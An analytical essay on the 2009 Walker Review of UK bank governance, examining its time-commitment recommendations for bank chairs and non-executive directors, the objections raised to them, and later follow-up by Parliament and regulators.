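# Near-full-time bank chairs and longer non-executive hours: the 2009 Walker Review, its record in UK banks and its fit for AI developers

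## UK bank boards before 2009 and what the Walker Review was asked to fix

The Walker Review was a 2009 inquiry into the governance of British banks, meaning how their owners and directors choose, direct and check the people who manage them. Sir David Walker, a former regulator and investment banker, carried it out for the British government after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, in which the state had to rescue several of the country's largest lenders. He published a consultation paper on 16 July 2009 and his final recommendations on 26 November. Both focused on boards of directors, especially the non-executive directors, who have no part in running the bank. They also dealt at length with bankers' pay and the conduct of big shareholders.

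### How a British board works

Listed companies in Britain normally have a unitary board. Executives, who manage the company full time, sit on it with non-executive directors (NEDs), whose job is to question and oversee them. All directors have the same legal duties. The main one, under the Companies Act 2006, is to promote the success of the company for the benefit of its shareholders, with regard to employees, customers, the community and the long term. A court may still expect less detailed knowledge from an NED than from an executive because, as the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) noted in *The Combined Code on Corporate Governance* (2008), NEDs usually give the company far less of their time.

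In Germany and some neighbouring countries, by contrast, a supervisory board meets separately from the managers and can block their plans. Walker (2009) considered this two-tier model in the final version of *A review of corporate governance in UK banks and other financial industry entities* and rejected it. Supervisory directors did not seem to him to get information as good or as prompt as NEDs on a unitary board would expect, and they lost the chance to debate with managers in the same room. He also saw no sign that two-tier boards had done any better in the run-up to the crisis.

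The chief executive of a British company runs the business, proposes strategy to the board and carries it out once the board has agreed. The chair runs the board, sets its agenda and has to make sure that directors receive accurate, timely and clear information. Control over information gives the chair considerable power, because NEDs learn about the company largely from papers written by its managers. Under the FRC's Code, one person should not hold both posts, and a chief executive should not go on to chair the same company. Walker defended this separation after giving evidence to MPs; City A.M.'s *Walker lambasts old boys culture* reports that he wanted a "dynamic tension" between the two.

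At least half the board, excluding the chair, should be independent non-executive directors. Recent employment at the company, business ties with it or more than nine years on its board all count against independence. Committees of these directors do the detailed work. The audit committee covers the accounts and internal controls, the remuneration committee handles executives' pay, and the nomination committee finds new directors. Before 2009, a separate risk committee was optional. If a company had none, the audit committee or the whole board reviewed its risk management.

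Very little of this was law. The FRC's Code had worked by "comply or explain" since 1992. A listed company had to follow each provision or tell its shareholders why it did not, and they could then accept the explanation or use their votes. (Grant Thornton's *A changing landscape* records that the FRC renamed the document the UK Corporate Governance Code in June 2010.) Walker found that banks generally explained their departures from the Code, though the explanations varied in quality and some investors treated the rule as "comply or else". The Financial Services Authority (FSA), which supervised the banks, checked that an explanation existed but did not assess its quality.

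So the arrangement relied on shareholders, who had little influence over the banks. The House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Banking Crisis* (2009) includes evidence from Peter Chambers of the fund manager Legal & General, who told MPs that in early 2008 his firm had asked the chair or chief executive of every major bank about capital. All of them answered that they had no need to raise more, and one insisted that there were no circumstances in which it would. Six weeks later that bank was asking its shareholders to buy new shares. The report also describes how officials managing the government's new stakes in Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) and Lloyds met the two banks' heads of risk, one of whom said that no shareholder had ever asked to see them before.

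### Why a bank's failure is different

An ordinary company that takes too much risk hurts its shareholders, its staff and perhaps its main creditors. A bank can do much wider damage, partly because it borrows most of the money it lends. This leverage magnifies shareholders' losses, so if their capital equals 4 per cent of the bank's assets, a 4 per cent fall in the value of those assets wipes it out. Depositors can also withdraw much of the borrowed money at short notice. Walker argued that a consumer brand can survive a scandal, but a bank whose depositors lose confidence may not, and its collapse spreads to other banks and to firms that depend on them for credit.

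Governments therefore step in when banks fail. Shareholders can lose only what they put in, but in Walker's account taxpayers had turned out to carry a liability with no effective limit. According to Out-Law, the British government put £45.5 billion of equity into RBS, and the stake was worth about £20 billion by the time the FSA reported on the bank's failure in 2011. Adair Turner, then the FSA's chair, said in a statement included in Finextra's *FSA publishes report into failure of RBS* that when most companies make mistakes, it is for shareholders to punish the management by firing it, but that the public also has a stake when a bank fails.

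This is hard to reconcile with a board's duty to its shareholders. Walker conceded that some bank shareholders and boards may have been entirely rational in borrowing as much as the regulator allowed, because the returns justified the risk to themselves. Several people urged him to extend directors' legal duties to depositors or taxpayers, or to create a "non-executive director for public interest". He refused because he thought directors already had a long list of accountabilities and that adding to it "would hinder rather than help". He argued that the public and the shareholders both want the bank to avoid ruin, so a board that properly protects its shareholders also protects everyone else.

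That is true only until the shareholders' capital is gone. After that, further losses cost them nothing, so a board loyal only to them has no financial reason to limit those losses. Walker left that part of the problem to regulators and their capital rules.

He also said that a bank's risks can change faster than those of other companies. The board of a drug or oil company approves a research or exploration budget in advance and can control the spending from then on. A bank's exposures move with the markets, and its board finds it much harder to control the capital at stake by releasing it in stages. Executives monitor those exposures daily, but he thought the whole board had to follow them far more closely than directors elsewhere follow their company's risks.

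### A City insider's commission

The Chancellor, Alistair Darling, launched the Review on 9 February 2009 with the business secretary, Peter Mandelson, and the financial services secretary, Paul Myners. Risk.net's *UK Treasury announces review of board-level risk* reported Darling as saying that corporate governance should be "the first line of defence" and should have been far more effective in calling bank executives to account. The terms of reference covered risk management at board level, including the incentives in pay; the skills and independence of directors; the work of board committees; the role of institutional shareholders; and how British practice compared with that abroad. In April the government extended the Review to other financial institutions, such as life insurers, though banks remained the main subject.

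Walker began his career at the Treasury, and had since been an executive director of the Bank of England and chaired the Securities and Investments Board, the FSA's forerunner. He had also been deputy chair of Lloyds TSB and chair of Morgan Stanley International, the American investment bank's London arm, which he still advised in 2009. (He became chair of Barclays in 2012.) Many people thought this background made him the wrong choice. Tax Research UK, a campaigner's blog, asked why Darling had appointed a banker. Myners had assured the Treasury Committee that Walker was measured but "does not pull his punches", but in May the committee said it was "not convinced" that someone with such close links to the City of London was the ideal person for the job.

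Walker's background showed to some extent in the result. He kept the unitary board, the existing statutory duties and a voluntary code that he valued partly because the directors it governs feel they own it. Yet he also rejected a cap on non-executive directors' personal liability that would have suited them very well, and he proposed disclosure of high pay that he believed would make British rules on bankers' pay tougher than those of any other major jurisdiction. The July paper, *A review of corporate governance in UK banks and other financial industry entities* (2009), invited comments until 1 October and drew over 180 written submissions, most of which he published. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2009) reported a week after the draft came out that some bankers called it bureaucratic and populist, while other commentators found it "feeble". By the time of the final version, The Independent's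 *How to bank on better governance* called the "City old boy" label unfair to Walker and his report.

### The missing step

Walker concluded that bank boards had failed more because of how they behaved than how they were organised. In his view, executives should present a major proposal, the board should challenge it in a disciplined way and then decide, and the executives should have full authority to carry out the decision. In too many banks, the board had skipped the challenge. In his July paper Walker attributed this failure to "some" boards, but by November he had changed the word to "many".

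Walker thought ignorance only partly explained why it dropped out. A lack of financial expertise had mattered at some banks, but several that came close to collapse had plenty of experts on their boards. HBOS, for example, needed a rescue in 2008, yet its former chair, Lord Stevenson, told the Treasury Committee that his NEDs had included a former treasurer of Bank of America and a former finance director of Legal & General. Walker suspected that the presence of such people could even do harm by giving the other NEDs false comfort.

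The other obstacles to challenge were social. Framing a good question about a complex product is hard, and a non-executive director who is unsure of the subject may keep quiet. Colleagues can see a challenge as disruptive or disloyal, and then take silence for agreement. A lone doubter feels more isolated on a larger board, and bank boards were large. Deloitte's research for the Review found that they had a median of 16 members in 2007/08, when the average across the FTSE 100, the hundred largest listed companies, was 10. Chief executives seldom reach the post by welcoming contradiction, and a long record of success makes them harder to challenge just when hubris makes challenge more necessary. Walker gave the chair the task of creating a boardroom where directors expect argument and executives feel they have gained from it.

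The MPs on the Treasury Committee had reached a similar view and put it more bluntly. They wrote that too many NEDs had behaved as members of a "cosy club". They blamed a shortage of time and banking knowledge and a narrow pool of recruits, and were surprised that some NEDs combined the role with running a FTSE 100 company.

Walker's main argument was that banks in the same country, with the same markets and the same regulator, had ended up in very different states, which "can only be fully explained" by how they were run. That is a reasonable inference about management in the broad sense, but weaker evidence about boardroom challenge, since the banks also differed in business model and in the acquisitions they had made, and a board can approve a bad acquisition after a vigorous debate. Walker acknowledged that academic research offered little guidance on whether NEDs improve a board's decisions.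 He also observed that banks whose former chief executive had become chair, against the Code's advice, seemed to have done relatively well. This fits his view that formal structure was not the main problem, but it also suggests that better rules may not fix it.

Others doubted that boards were the main problem. The Treasury Committee's earlier *Report on dealing with the failure of UK banks* (2009) attributed the crisis to many causes, including low real interest rates and a misplaced faith in financial innovation. Turner and the Governor of the Bank of England told the MPs they were sceptical that better NEDs would have prevented the crisis; Turner expected more from stronger rules on capital and liquidity. City A.M.'s *Walker's way* argued that if almost everyone in finance and government shared the same mistaken ideas, giving NEDs more power would change nothing, because they would agree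 with the executives anyway. Challenge from NEDs is useful only if they think differently from the executives or know something the executives have missed.

In *The Walker Review of corporate governance*, the Institute of Directors accepted the review's emphasis on behaviour but complained that its proposals on training directors and evaluating boards were not bold enough to match. The complaint has some merit. Courage is much harder for an official review to ask for than more days or a new committee.

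Walker wrote that better governance "cannot guarantee" that the crisis would not be repeated, but would make a repetition "materially less likely". He added what he called a critical reservation, that it would be unrealistic to rely on governance procedures alone to restrain banks and their shareholders if public policy again accommodated short-term risk-taking on very high leverage. Within those limits, he sought to strengthen boards through the chair's time, the other non-executives' time, and a risk committee with its advice.

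## The chair: about two-thirds of working time

The Walker Review demanded the most time from the chair. Under Recommendation 7, the chair of a major bank should give the bank "a substantial proportion of his or her time, probably around two-thirds". Walker wanted everyone to understand from the outset that the bank would, if necessary, come before the chair's other business commitments. Chairs of smaller or less complex banks, insurers and fund managers should give proportionately less.

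Walker gave the chair's time commitment only as a fraction. A working year is about 225 days after weekends, public holidays and leave, so two-thirds is 150 days, or a little over three days a week. He estimated that NEDs at major banks and insurers typically gave about 25 days a year in normal times, so the chair would work six times as many. He expected a major bank's chair to have "little time for other business activity", although the other 75 days would in theory leave room for two or three directorships elsewhere.

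### From a minimum to an estimate

The Walker Review's July draft was stricter. It covered the chair of any bank or other financial institution and put the share of working time at "probably not less than two-thirds". A chair who worked 135 days a year, or 60 per cent of working time, would have missed that minimum but could reasonably claim to meet the November wording. Walker reworded the recommendation because many respondents had told him that a single figure for every kind of firm was too prescriptive.

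Walker conceded very little for the largest banks. His reasoning in the July draft already referred to "something like a two-thirds time commitment" at "a major bank", and he kept both phrases in November. The July recommendation went further than that reasoning supported, and the final recommendation matches the reasoning. Insurers, fund managers and smaller banks gained much more from the change, because "proportionately less" sets no specific figure for their boards to meet.

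The promise to put the bank first stayed almost unchanged across both drafts. It addresses a weakness of part-time chairs, because a bank may run short of cash on a day when a chair who averages three days a week is not working. A financial crisis is also likely to trouble several companies at once, so a chair with a second large post may face two emergencies in the same week. Under the promise, the other company knows in advance that its director may be unavailable for a while. The promise also rules out some combinations of posts, because nobody can honestly promise two companies first call on their time. Walker did not define the "need" that would trigger the promise, so the chair and the board have to recognise a crisis early enough for the promise to matter.

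### What the chair does with the time

Walker arrived at two-thirds by judgement. He listed a bank chair's duties and concluded that nobody was likely to do them properly in much less time, even in calmer years than the ones just past. He did not estimate how many days each duty would take, so the case for the figure depends on the list.

The chair's first responsibility is the agenda. Walker thought that matters of process often took up time that boards needed for large decisions. He wanted the chair to protect that time and make sure that papers and presentations encouraged directors to discuss alternatives. A board that receives only one finished proposal can do little except approve it or embarrass the chief executive by objecting.

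Recommendation 9 makes this a duty, in slightly stronger terms than the Code. The Code required chairs to "facilitate the effective contribution" of NEDs and ensure "constructive relations" between them and the executives. Walker said the chair should "facilitate, encourage and expect" an "informed and critical contribution" from directors, particularly on risk and strategy. He also widened the chair's duty to keep directors informed, so that they should receive everything relevant to their obligations.

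Information is harder to secure than time on the agenda, because the executives produce it. Walker noted a concern that when the chief executive and perhaps the finance director are the only executives on a board, the chief executive can control what information reaches and leaves the board. A chair who is at the bank three days a week can hear directly from the heads of its businesses, which is much harder for someone who comes in once a month.

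Walker suggested that NEDs meet more often without the executives, probably before and after the main board meeting, so that they could share their thinking and develop alternative views. He admitted that this needed careful balance, because the whole board still has to agree on a strategy and support it. The chair should also review each NED's training every year and be readier than in the past to ask one who no longer contributes to leave, even in the middle of a term.

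Judging the chief executive is the chair's most delicate task. Walker wanted the chair and chief executive to respect and support each other, but warned that the other NEDs may end up isolated if the two are uncritically close, and that one or both may have to leave the board if they are always at odds. A chief executive who cannot establish authority in the company may not be up to the job. But one whose early success has put him or her beyond challenge ("possibly a control freak") is a major source of risk and will probably have to go. Walker thought that decision was ultimately for the chair, though the board would need to support it.

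The chair also has a particular role in setting the bank's risk strategy and talking regularly with its major shareholders. Before the board backs an acquisition or a new product, the chair has to make sure that directors have had the time and ability to identify the risks. The same applies to an existing strategy once markets have changed.

Meetings and agendas would hardly fill 150 days a year. The chair also has to learn enough about a large bank, from enough people in it, to tell whether a confident chief executive is right, and that can take any amount of time. This work is the strongest argument for Walker's two-thirds, but it is also the part of the chair's job closest to what the executives do.

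### Experience and pay

Under Recommendation 8, a chair should have both relevant financial experience and a record of successful leadership on a significant board. Walker accepted that banks would rarely find the ideal combination in one person, and where they could not, he put leadership first. He thought a financier was unlikely to succeed without proven ability in a senior boardroom role, such as chief executive or chair of a committee. Someone from outside finance could do the job only with "wholly exceptional" experience of leading another major board. He reasoned that an able newcomer can learn about banking fairly quickly through a good induction programme, but a major bank cannot risk having a chair who is "learning leadership on the job".

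In November he made the recommendation conditional on the other directors having enough financial experience between them and on the chair receiving an intensive induction and continuing training. The Investment Management Association, which represented fund managers, had agreed that leadership deserved particular weight, but considered some industry experience important and asked for training to keep the chair's knowledge up to date. Giving leadership more weight than banking experience strengthens the case for more days, because an outsider needs many of them to learn the business.

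Walker said the chair's fee should reflect any extra time the job now took. He gave oversight of the increase to the senior independent director (SID), an NED who acts as a sounding board for the chair and a go-between for the other NEDs, in consultation with the head of the remuneration committee. That keeps chairs from setting their own pay. But the higher fee also means that a chair who has given up other posts and earns most of his or her income from one bank has more to lose by falling out with the people there.

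### Would the chair become a second chief executive?

The International Underwriting Association of London, a trade body for insurers, objected to the extra days. It warned, in a comment Walker quoted, that chairs might become too dominant, "almost acting in an executive capacity", and that governance could suffer.

This could happen in two ways. A constantly present chair may start giving instructions, until managers no longer know whose orders to follow and the board can no longer hold the chief executive responsible for the results. Or the chair may help shape a proposal so early that he or she can no longer question it when it reaches the board. In that case the NEDs lose most, because they face a chair and a chief executive who have already agreed.

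Walker replied in paragraph 4.19 that the chair of a major bank does not have an executive role. The chair should not "compromise or interfere with" the ability of the chief executive and management team to carry out the agreed strategy, but has a "pivotal and wholly special position" between the executives and the NEDs. He had written almost the same thing in July, before the Association responded. His reply describes well enough how a chair should behave, but it does not explain what would stop a chair from behaving differently.

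Walker's response to a similar idea makes this reply harder to accept. In both drafts he rejected a suggestion that one or more ordinary NEDs should work full time at the bank while staying out of its management. He thought it underestimated how hard it is to be both full-time and non-executive, and he feared that such constant oversight would impede the executives. This is very close to the Association's objection, which he accepted for an NED working 225 days but not for a chair working 150.

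Walker did not explain why the danger should become serious only somewhere between two-thirds and full time. One possible defence is that the chair has a defined job to fill the time, while a full-time NED might have little to do except watch the managers. Another is that the remaining third of the year can keep the chair in touch with life outside the bank.

Walker's other recommendations offer more protection, because they make others responsible for watching the chair. In the July draft he expected the SID to step in if the chair and chief executive were so close that NEDs could not challenge effectively, or if the chair would not repair a board that was working badly. One chair told him that the SID is "the person you need to have and hope you never have to use". Recommendation 10 also put the chair up for election every year. Responses were split about evenly. The Confederation of British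 Industry, an employers' group, called a yearly vote on the chair alone "something of a 'nuclear option'" and feared that it would shift accountability from the whole board to one person. Walker kept the proposal and asked boards to consider annual elections for all their members. Shareholders can use the annual vote against a chair whose bank is visibly in trouble, but they are unlikely to know if the chair has quietly taken over part of the chief executive's job.

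### Former chief executives in the chair

Walker thought that banks which promoted their own chief executives to chair had done relatively well, both in the crisis and over a longer period. This suggests that distance from management is not what makes a good chair. He made the remark while arguing that the Code's independence test wasted expertise. The test ruled out anyone who had worked for the company in the previous five years, and retired bankers were understandably reluctant to join the boards of their old rivals, so the industry lost their experience.

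This is thin evidence. Walker did not name the banks or give any figures, and Britain has few large banks to compare. Cause and effect may also run the other way. A board is more likely to offer the chair to a chief executive who has done well, so the banks with promoted chief executives would tend to be sounder already.

A later study by Harkin, Mare and Crook (2019), *Independence in Bank Governance Structure*, gave the idea some indirect support. They used data on UK banks from 2003 to 2012 and estimated risk and return together, because each affects the other. They found that separating the posts of chair and chief executive increased a bank's risk without a matching increase in its return. The support is only indirect because they compared banks where one person holds both posts with banks where two people do, and the posts remain separate when a former chief executive hands over management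 and becomes chair.

Walker concluded that independence is essentially a matter of "mind and spirit", character and judgement, and that a director who combines these with industry experience is the most likely to challenge well. He did not think the Code necessarily needed to change. He thought a board that wanted a former executive should appoint one and explain why, and that shareholders should be flexible in return.

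The same reasoning supports the case for a two-thirds chair, who will hardly be an outsider after working three days a week for a few years. But it depends on a quality that nobody can reliably check in advance. A former chief executive knows where the bank's risks are partly because he or she took many of them, and may find it hard to support a successor who wants to reverse course.

### The push for a full-time chair

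In June 2013 the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards tried to go further than Walker. Both Houses had appointed its ten MPs and peers, under the Conservative MP Andrew Tyrie, after the scandal over bank staff manipulating Libor, a benchmark interest rate. In *Changing banking for good* (2013), the Commission recommended that a full-time chair should be the norm at a major financial institution, and that the chair of a large bank should usually hold no other large commercial post, even a non-executive one. It also used the phrase "near full-time", so the limit on other posts is the clearer test.

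The members had received no evidence that a two-thirds commitment had led chairs of major banks to "go native", meaning to adopt the managers' point of view. They thought this risk "may have been overstated" for a full-time chair too, and that a partly disengaged chair was likely to be the greater danger.

That absence of evidence does not prove much, because few people had chaired a major British bank on Walker's terms, none of them for as long as four years, and a chair who has come to side with management is unlikely to report it. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards also found that the chairs of failed banks were often too close to their chief executives and became "cheerleaders" for them, though it did not connect this with their hours. It added that failures had occurred on boards whose non-executives gave significantly different amounts of time. This counts against the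 idea that time alone determines whether a board fails, and the Commission conceded that structural or procedural changes to boards "would not have prevented the last crisis".

Personal responsibility was a better argument for a near-full-time chair. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards complained that top bankers had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. It proposed a Senior Persons Regime, in which a bank would assign each key responsibility to a named individual who would answer to the regulators for it. The chair would answer for the board's effectiveness, for open debate and for the non-executive directors' access to information and resources. The chair would also set standards for the whole bank, meet the head of every board committee separately each year and, preferably, oversee the whistleblowing procedures. A chair who may be penalised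 for failing in these duties needs enough time to carry them out, and should not be able to use other commitments as an excuse.

The Commission wanted to stop the chair from getting too close to the chief executive by supervising the chair, without limiting the chair's hours. Each year the SID would assess whether the chair was leading the board well and keeping enough distance, and would explain that assessment to the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which had replaced the FSA that spring. The chair would also have a well-resourced office to do independent research for the NEDs, so that they relied less on managers' papers.

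The official replies gave more support to resourcing the chair's office than to the full-time norm. In July 2013 the UK Government agreed that the office should be well resourced, "to avoid the risk of CEOs trying to run chairs". On the full-time norm, it replied that the PRA already required directors to commit sufficient time and that a new European banking directive, CRD4, strictly limited the number of directorships they could hold. It asked the PRA and FCA to consider anything further. Neither rule is equivalent to the Commission's norm, because the PRA's requirement doesn't specify how much time is sufficient and a limit on directorships still allows a second large post unless the limit is one.

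The FRC (2013) replied within days of the Commission's report. Because its Code applied to all listed companies, it wanted good evidence before changing anything. It agreed to examine whether it matters who leads the nomination committee. The Commission had raised this question because many people believed that the selection process weeded out "natural challengers". A chair who leads that committee helps to choose the NEDs who are meant to keep the chair in check. The FRC did not mention the full-time norm. In *Our response to the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards*, the FCA undertook to act on most of the 58 recommendations that concerned it and to consult on the Senior Persons Regime in 2014.

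The Bank of England (2013), of which the PRA was then part, came closest to agreeing. In October it listed the full-time chair among the recommendations it intended to meet, subject to consultation, legislation or the work of other authorities. But the same entry covered the chair's new responsibilities and the SID's annual assessment, so it is hard to tell how firmly the Bank supported the full-time norm. In the accompanying text, the Bank agreed with the aims of strengthening the chair's leadership and resourcing the chair's office properly, but did not mention the chair's hours or other directorships.

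## Other non-executives: 30 to 36 days a year and dedicated support

Walker also wanted more time from the other NEDs, though far less than from the chair. In Recommendation 3 of the July draft, he proposed that every NED of a major bank give at least 30 to 36 days a year, and that this be written into the letter of appointment. In November he asked this of only "several" NEDs.

Walker took 25 days a year as the norm. This was a rough estimate that left out the two crisis years, when many non-executives had given much more time. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *Walker Review of Corporate Governance in UK Banks and Financial Institutions* put the average at 20 to 25 days. Walker wanted an increase of 20 to 44 per cent over the 25 days. His July press release, carried in Mondo Visione's *Walker Review Proposes Fundamental Changes To Strengthen UK Bank Governance* (2009), rounded this to "up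 to 50% more time on the job".

Several people with experience of the role had said it needed more time. Adair Turner of the FSA, a former bank NED, told the Treasury Committee that doing the job professionally took "a hell of a lot of time". Paul Myners, the financial services secretary, wanted a debate about whether it should be a part-time job at all. Walker called for more time because audit committees had more to do and he was proposing a separate risk committee as well. He expected the heads of the main committees to need the most extra time, but he wanted every NED to spend time with executives inside the business as well as reading the board papers.

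### What the extra days would buy

Thirty-six days is 16 per cent of a 225-day working year, or three days a month. Walker did not divide up the days, but by a rough estimate, board and committee meetings could take 26 of them. If the board meets ten times a year, and each meeting takes a director one day to attend and another to prepare for by reading the papers, that is 20 days. A seat on a committee that meets six times, with half a day for each meeting and half a day for its papers, adds six.

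On these assumptions, a director would use up the old 25 days before visiting any part of the bank. A director who gives 36 days would have ten left, but a seat on the new risk committee would take six of them, leaving four for learning the business at first hand. Much of the increase could therefore go on additional meetings.

The effect on the whole board depends on how many NEDs work longer. The table assumes ten NEDs besides the chair, giving 250 days in total at the old rate. Walker never defined "several", so the figure of four is only an illustration.

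| Who gives more time | At 30 days each | At 33 days each | At 36 days each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four NEDs, with six still at 25 days | 270 days (+8%) | 282 days (+13%) | 294 days (+18%) |
| All ten NEDs | 300 days (+20%) | 330 days (+32%) | 360 days (+44%) |

At the midpoint of 33 days, the July version adds 80 days and the November version adds 32. The left-hand column is the safer guide to what Walker strictly required, because a director who gives 30 days has met a minimum of "30 to 36".

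Walker made other changes in November. The general call for more time now applied to NEDs "as a group", and only at FTSE 100 banks and life insurers. If a new director could not give 30 days, the letter of appointment should state the figure agreed with the board. Shareholders could ask to see the terms of these letters. Accountancy Age's *Walker calls for tougher non-exec role* reported the 30 to 36 days without mentioning that they now applied only to some directors.

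### Who could not spare the time

Banks and investors had lobbied heavily against the July minimum. In early November Walker told the Financial Times that he had never intended to exclude serving chief executives of other companies from bank boards. Tax Research's *Walker tempers view on non-executives* (2009) quoted the remark and replied that he should have excluded them. The blogger thought that meetings alone would take at least ten days a year, and that a director who could not manage a month a year could not be doing the job.

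Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM), which invests Norway's oil fund and held about £32 billion of British shares, objected to the fixed number of days. It agreed that NEDs should give more time, but thought each director, and ultimately the chair, should decide how much. NBIM also argued, in its letter to the FRC, *Consultation on the Combined Code*, that a good explanation for departing from a rule can be worth more than compliance. Walker's final wording requires no such explanation, because an appointment letter that sets fewer than 30 days has to state only the number.

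The Institute of Chartered Secretaries and Administrators (ICSA), the professional body for company secretaries, was more worried about recruitment. It told Walker that companies would become less able and less willing to let their own executives take outside board seats. Other respondents made a similar point about directors from overseas. Serving executives and overseas directors bring knowledge that a board of retired British bankers may lack, but they were unlikely to have many more days to give.

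Bender's *Change for the Better?* reports the same concern from a September 2009 meeting of nine audit committee chairs from leading companies. They feared that a longer formal commitment would exclude serving chief executives and finance directors. They also felt that non-executives already gave enough time, though they were judging their own hours and thinking mainly of companies outside finance.

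The objection has some force, since someone who runs a large company today knows things about markets and managers that a retired executive may have forgotten. But the new minimum of 30 days a year was only five more than the old average. If that increase would have driven these directors away, some of them were probably already giving well under 25 days.

In a March speech excerpted in Labour and Capital's *Myners speech to NAPF* (2009), Myners asked whether it was inconsistent to expect so much time and expertise from NEDs while recruiting them from among working executives. Walker's November wording lets a board have some directors with time and others with current experience. MPs returned to the question in the Treasury Committee's *Terms of reference* (2012) for a new inquiry, asking whether executives of FTSE 100 companies should be able to serve as NEDs elsewhere.

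The National Association of Pension Funds (NAPF) made the more practical criticism that directors need the most time when they first join a board and when the company is in a crisis, and have to be available then. Although the audit committee chairs at Bender's meeting disliked a minimum, they supported the idea of new directors doubling their hours in the first year. A director on 25 days would then work 50, well above anything in Recommendation 3.

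Walker dealt with the first year through induction, but he did much less about crises. He asked the chair to promise to put the bank first, but did not ask this of the other NEDs, even those who lead the audit or risk committee. For a NED who is also chief executive of another company, this omission matters more than the difference between 25 and 30 days a year.

### Output instead of hours

Walker responded to arguments about hours by saying that boards should focus on their "overall output" and not on "time input". He thought they could achieve more by spending less of their time on process and more on the largest questions. For example, if ten NEDs each work 25 days a year and spend half of that time on important matters, those matters get 125 days. Raising the share to 60 per cent gives 150 days, the same as if each NED worked 30 days and still spent half of them on important matters.

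Walker had already made this argument in July, alongside the stricter minimum, so it does not explain why he later relaxed it. The case for diversity, which he added in November, seems to have changed the recommendation. The earlier argument also has a practical weakness, because shareholders can read a number in a letter but cannot see what a board discusses or how well. Walker also expected the FSA to take up more of the NEDs' time, which would use up some of any time a board saved on process.

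On the midpoint figures, the softening removed 48 of the 80 extra days. How much that matters depends on who gives the remaining 32. If the directors who lead the main committees give them, the board gets its extra time where Walker thought it most necessary. The lawyer Pickford (2009), in *Walker*, thought it might not matter if some NEDs gave more time than others, as long as together they gave enough to hold the executives to account.

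But four directors may come to know the bank well while the other six rely on them, even though all ten have the same legal duties. Walker suspected that financial experts on a board could give their colleagues false comfort, and well-informed directors could have the same effect. The wording is also vague enough to let a reluctant board change very little. Three NEDs on 30 days could count as "several", and if the other seven stayed at 25, their total time would rise by only 6 per cent.

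A director can spend 36 days a year on a bank and still ask no useful questions, so the original minimum would not have guaranteed attention either. But it would have forced some people with too many posts to give some up. Under the final version, a board that wants such a person can agree to fewer days.

### Learning the business

More days help little if a director does not understand the bank. Under Recommendation 1, the board should hold regular sessions on particular parts of the business, and each NED should have a personal programme of induction, training and development, which the chair reviews with them every year. Walker found existing practice "quite variable" and clearly unsatisfactory.

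He left the details to each board but described some methods that had worked. A senior executive might mentor a new NED, or an outside course might cover a subject such as risk management. Mentoring by an executive is an efficient way to learn how a bank works, but the NED then first learns about the bank from someone whose proposals he or she will later have to question, so the NED needs other sources as well.

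In November Walker extended the programme to executive directors, to cover parts of the business they do not run. On a unitary board, the head of the high-street branches shares responsibility for the trading floor but may understand it no better than a NED does. The FRC's *2009 Review of the Combined Code* (2009) took up part of the idea for all listed companies, proposing that the chair agree a development plan with each director and review it regularly.

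The Institute of Directors (IoD) wanted more than this. It thought directors should become more like members of a traditional profession, with continuing training requirements and an ethical framework, and it regretted that Walker had not mentioned its own Chartered Director qualification. The IoD had an obvious interest in promoting that qualification, and admitted that it does little to teach directors about a particular industry. The Treasury Committee had suggested considering whether some or all of the banks' NEDs should be required to hold professional qualifications in banking or a relevant field such as accountancy, which addressed the banks' problem more directly. Walker adopted neither idea, and his programme would teach directors about their own bank without any outside test of what they had learned.

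### Support from inside the bank

Part-time directors also need someone to find things out for them. Under Recommendation 2, the board should provide "dedicated support" for NEDs on any matter where they need advice beyond what the normal board process gives them. A NED who does not understand a paper on the bank's mortgage bonds, for example, could then ask someone other than the executive who wrote it to explain it.

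Dedicated support for NEDs had wide backing in 2009. Myners had suggested that NEDs might have their own support and commission reports independently of management. The Treasury Committee saw a strong case for dedicated support or a secretariat. The House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee, in *Banking Supervision and Regulation* (2009), said that larger firms should consider a permanent support staff for their NEDs. It also warned that a separate staff might damage the unitary board by setting one group of directors against the other, and that a small building society could not afford one.

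Walker left the arrangements to the chair and the board, but he described a dedicated resource under the group secretary. The group secretary is the company secretary of a large group, the officer who looks after the board's meetings, papers and procedures. The IoD had proposed much the same in its June submission, according to Corporate Law and Governance's *UK* (2009). Some respondents to the July draft had feared that Walker wanted a separate team to compete with the secretariat, and in November he made clear that he did not.

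The secretary is a practical choice because they already deal with every director, know where information is kept and can organise training. Walker insisted that the secretariat would need enough time and ability for the extra work, but he set no budget or number of staff.

Its weakness is that the secretary also works for the company and has to keep the executives' confidence. A member of the secretariat who helps a NED challenge a project the chief executive favours may worry about the consequences. ICSA later welcomed guidance that the remuneration committee, which consists of NEDs, should decide the company secretary's pay, as a positive step for the secretary's independence. Walker recommended this kind of protection for the chief risk officer in 2009, but not for the people who would support the NEDs.

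Walker disagreed with respondents who wanted NEDs to regularly use advisers from outside the company. He doubted that outsiders would give more dependable support than the secretariat, and he thought they could cause "needless friction with the executive". He suggested an exception only for the board's oversight of risk.

The Lords committee had reasoned the other way. It accepted that a request for outside advice can look like an attempt to undermine the executives, but thought that a standing arrangement might reduce this danger. That seems more convincing, because executives will infer that they are under suspicion if NEDs call in an adviser only when they distrust a proposal, but have no reason to take offence at advisers who come every year. John Varley, the chief executive of Barclays, told the Lords that his bank's audit and remuneration committees already took outside advice.

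The NAPF suggested that NEDs should report to shareholders each year on the quality of the information they received and how far they had sought external advice, which would have put some pressure on boards that never sought any. In 2013 the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards urged NEDs to make good use of their rights to information and to internal and external professional advice, and the FRC supported this recommendation.

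### The full-time NED

In paragraph 3.23 of the final report, Walker rejected the most radical answer to the shortage of time, which was to appoint full-time NEDs. He worried that a full-time NED would struggle to stay non-executive, but worried more that the director would hinder the executives in carrying out the agreed strategy.

That fear follows from his view that challenge should come before the board's decision, not after it. A NED who is in the building every day will see much of what happens after the decision, and may be tempted to reopen it with the managers concerned.

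If nine NEDs give 25 days each and a tenth gives 225, the tenth supplies half of the 450 days in total. The other nine would find it hard to disagree with that person about the facts, which is another difficulty that Walker did not raise. But the board would have 200 more days than when all ten gave 25. That is two and a half times the increase from raising all ten to 33 days, the midpoint of the July minimum.

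Walker relied on the chair's non-executive role to keep a chair who works 150 days a year from getting involved in management. The proposal for full-time non-executive directors explicitly banned them from executive work, but he did not trust that ban to be enough.

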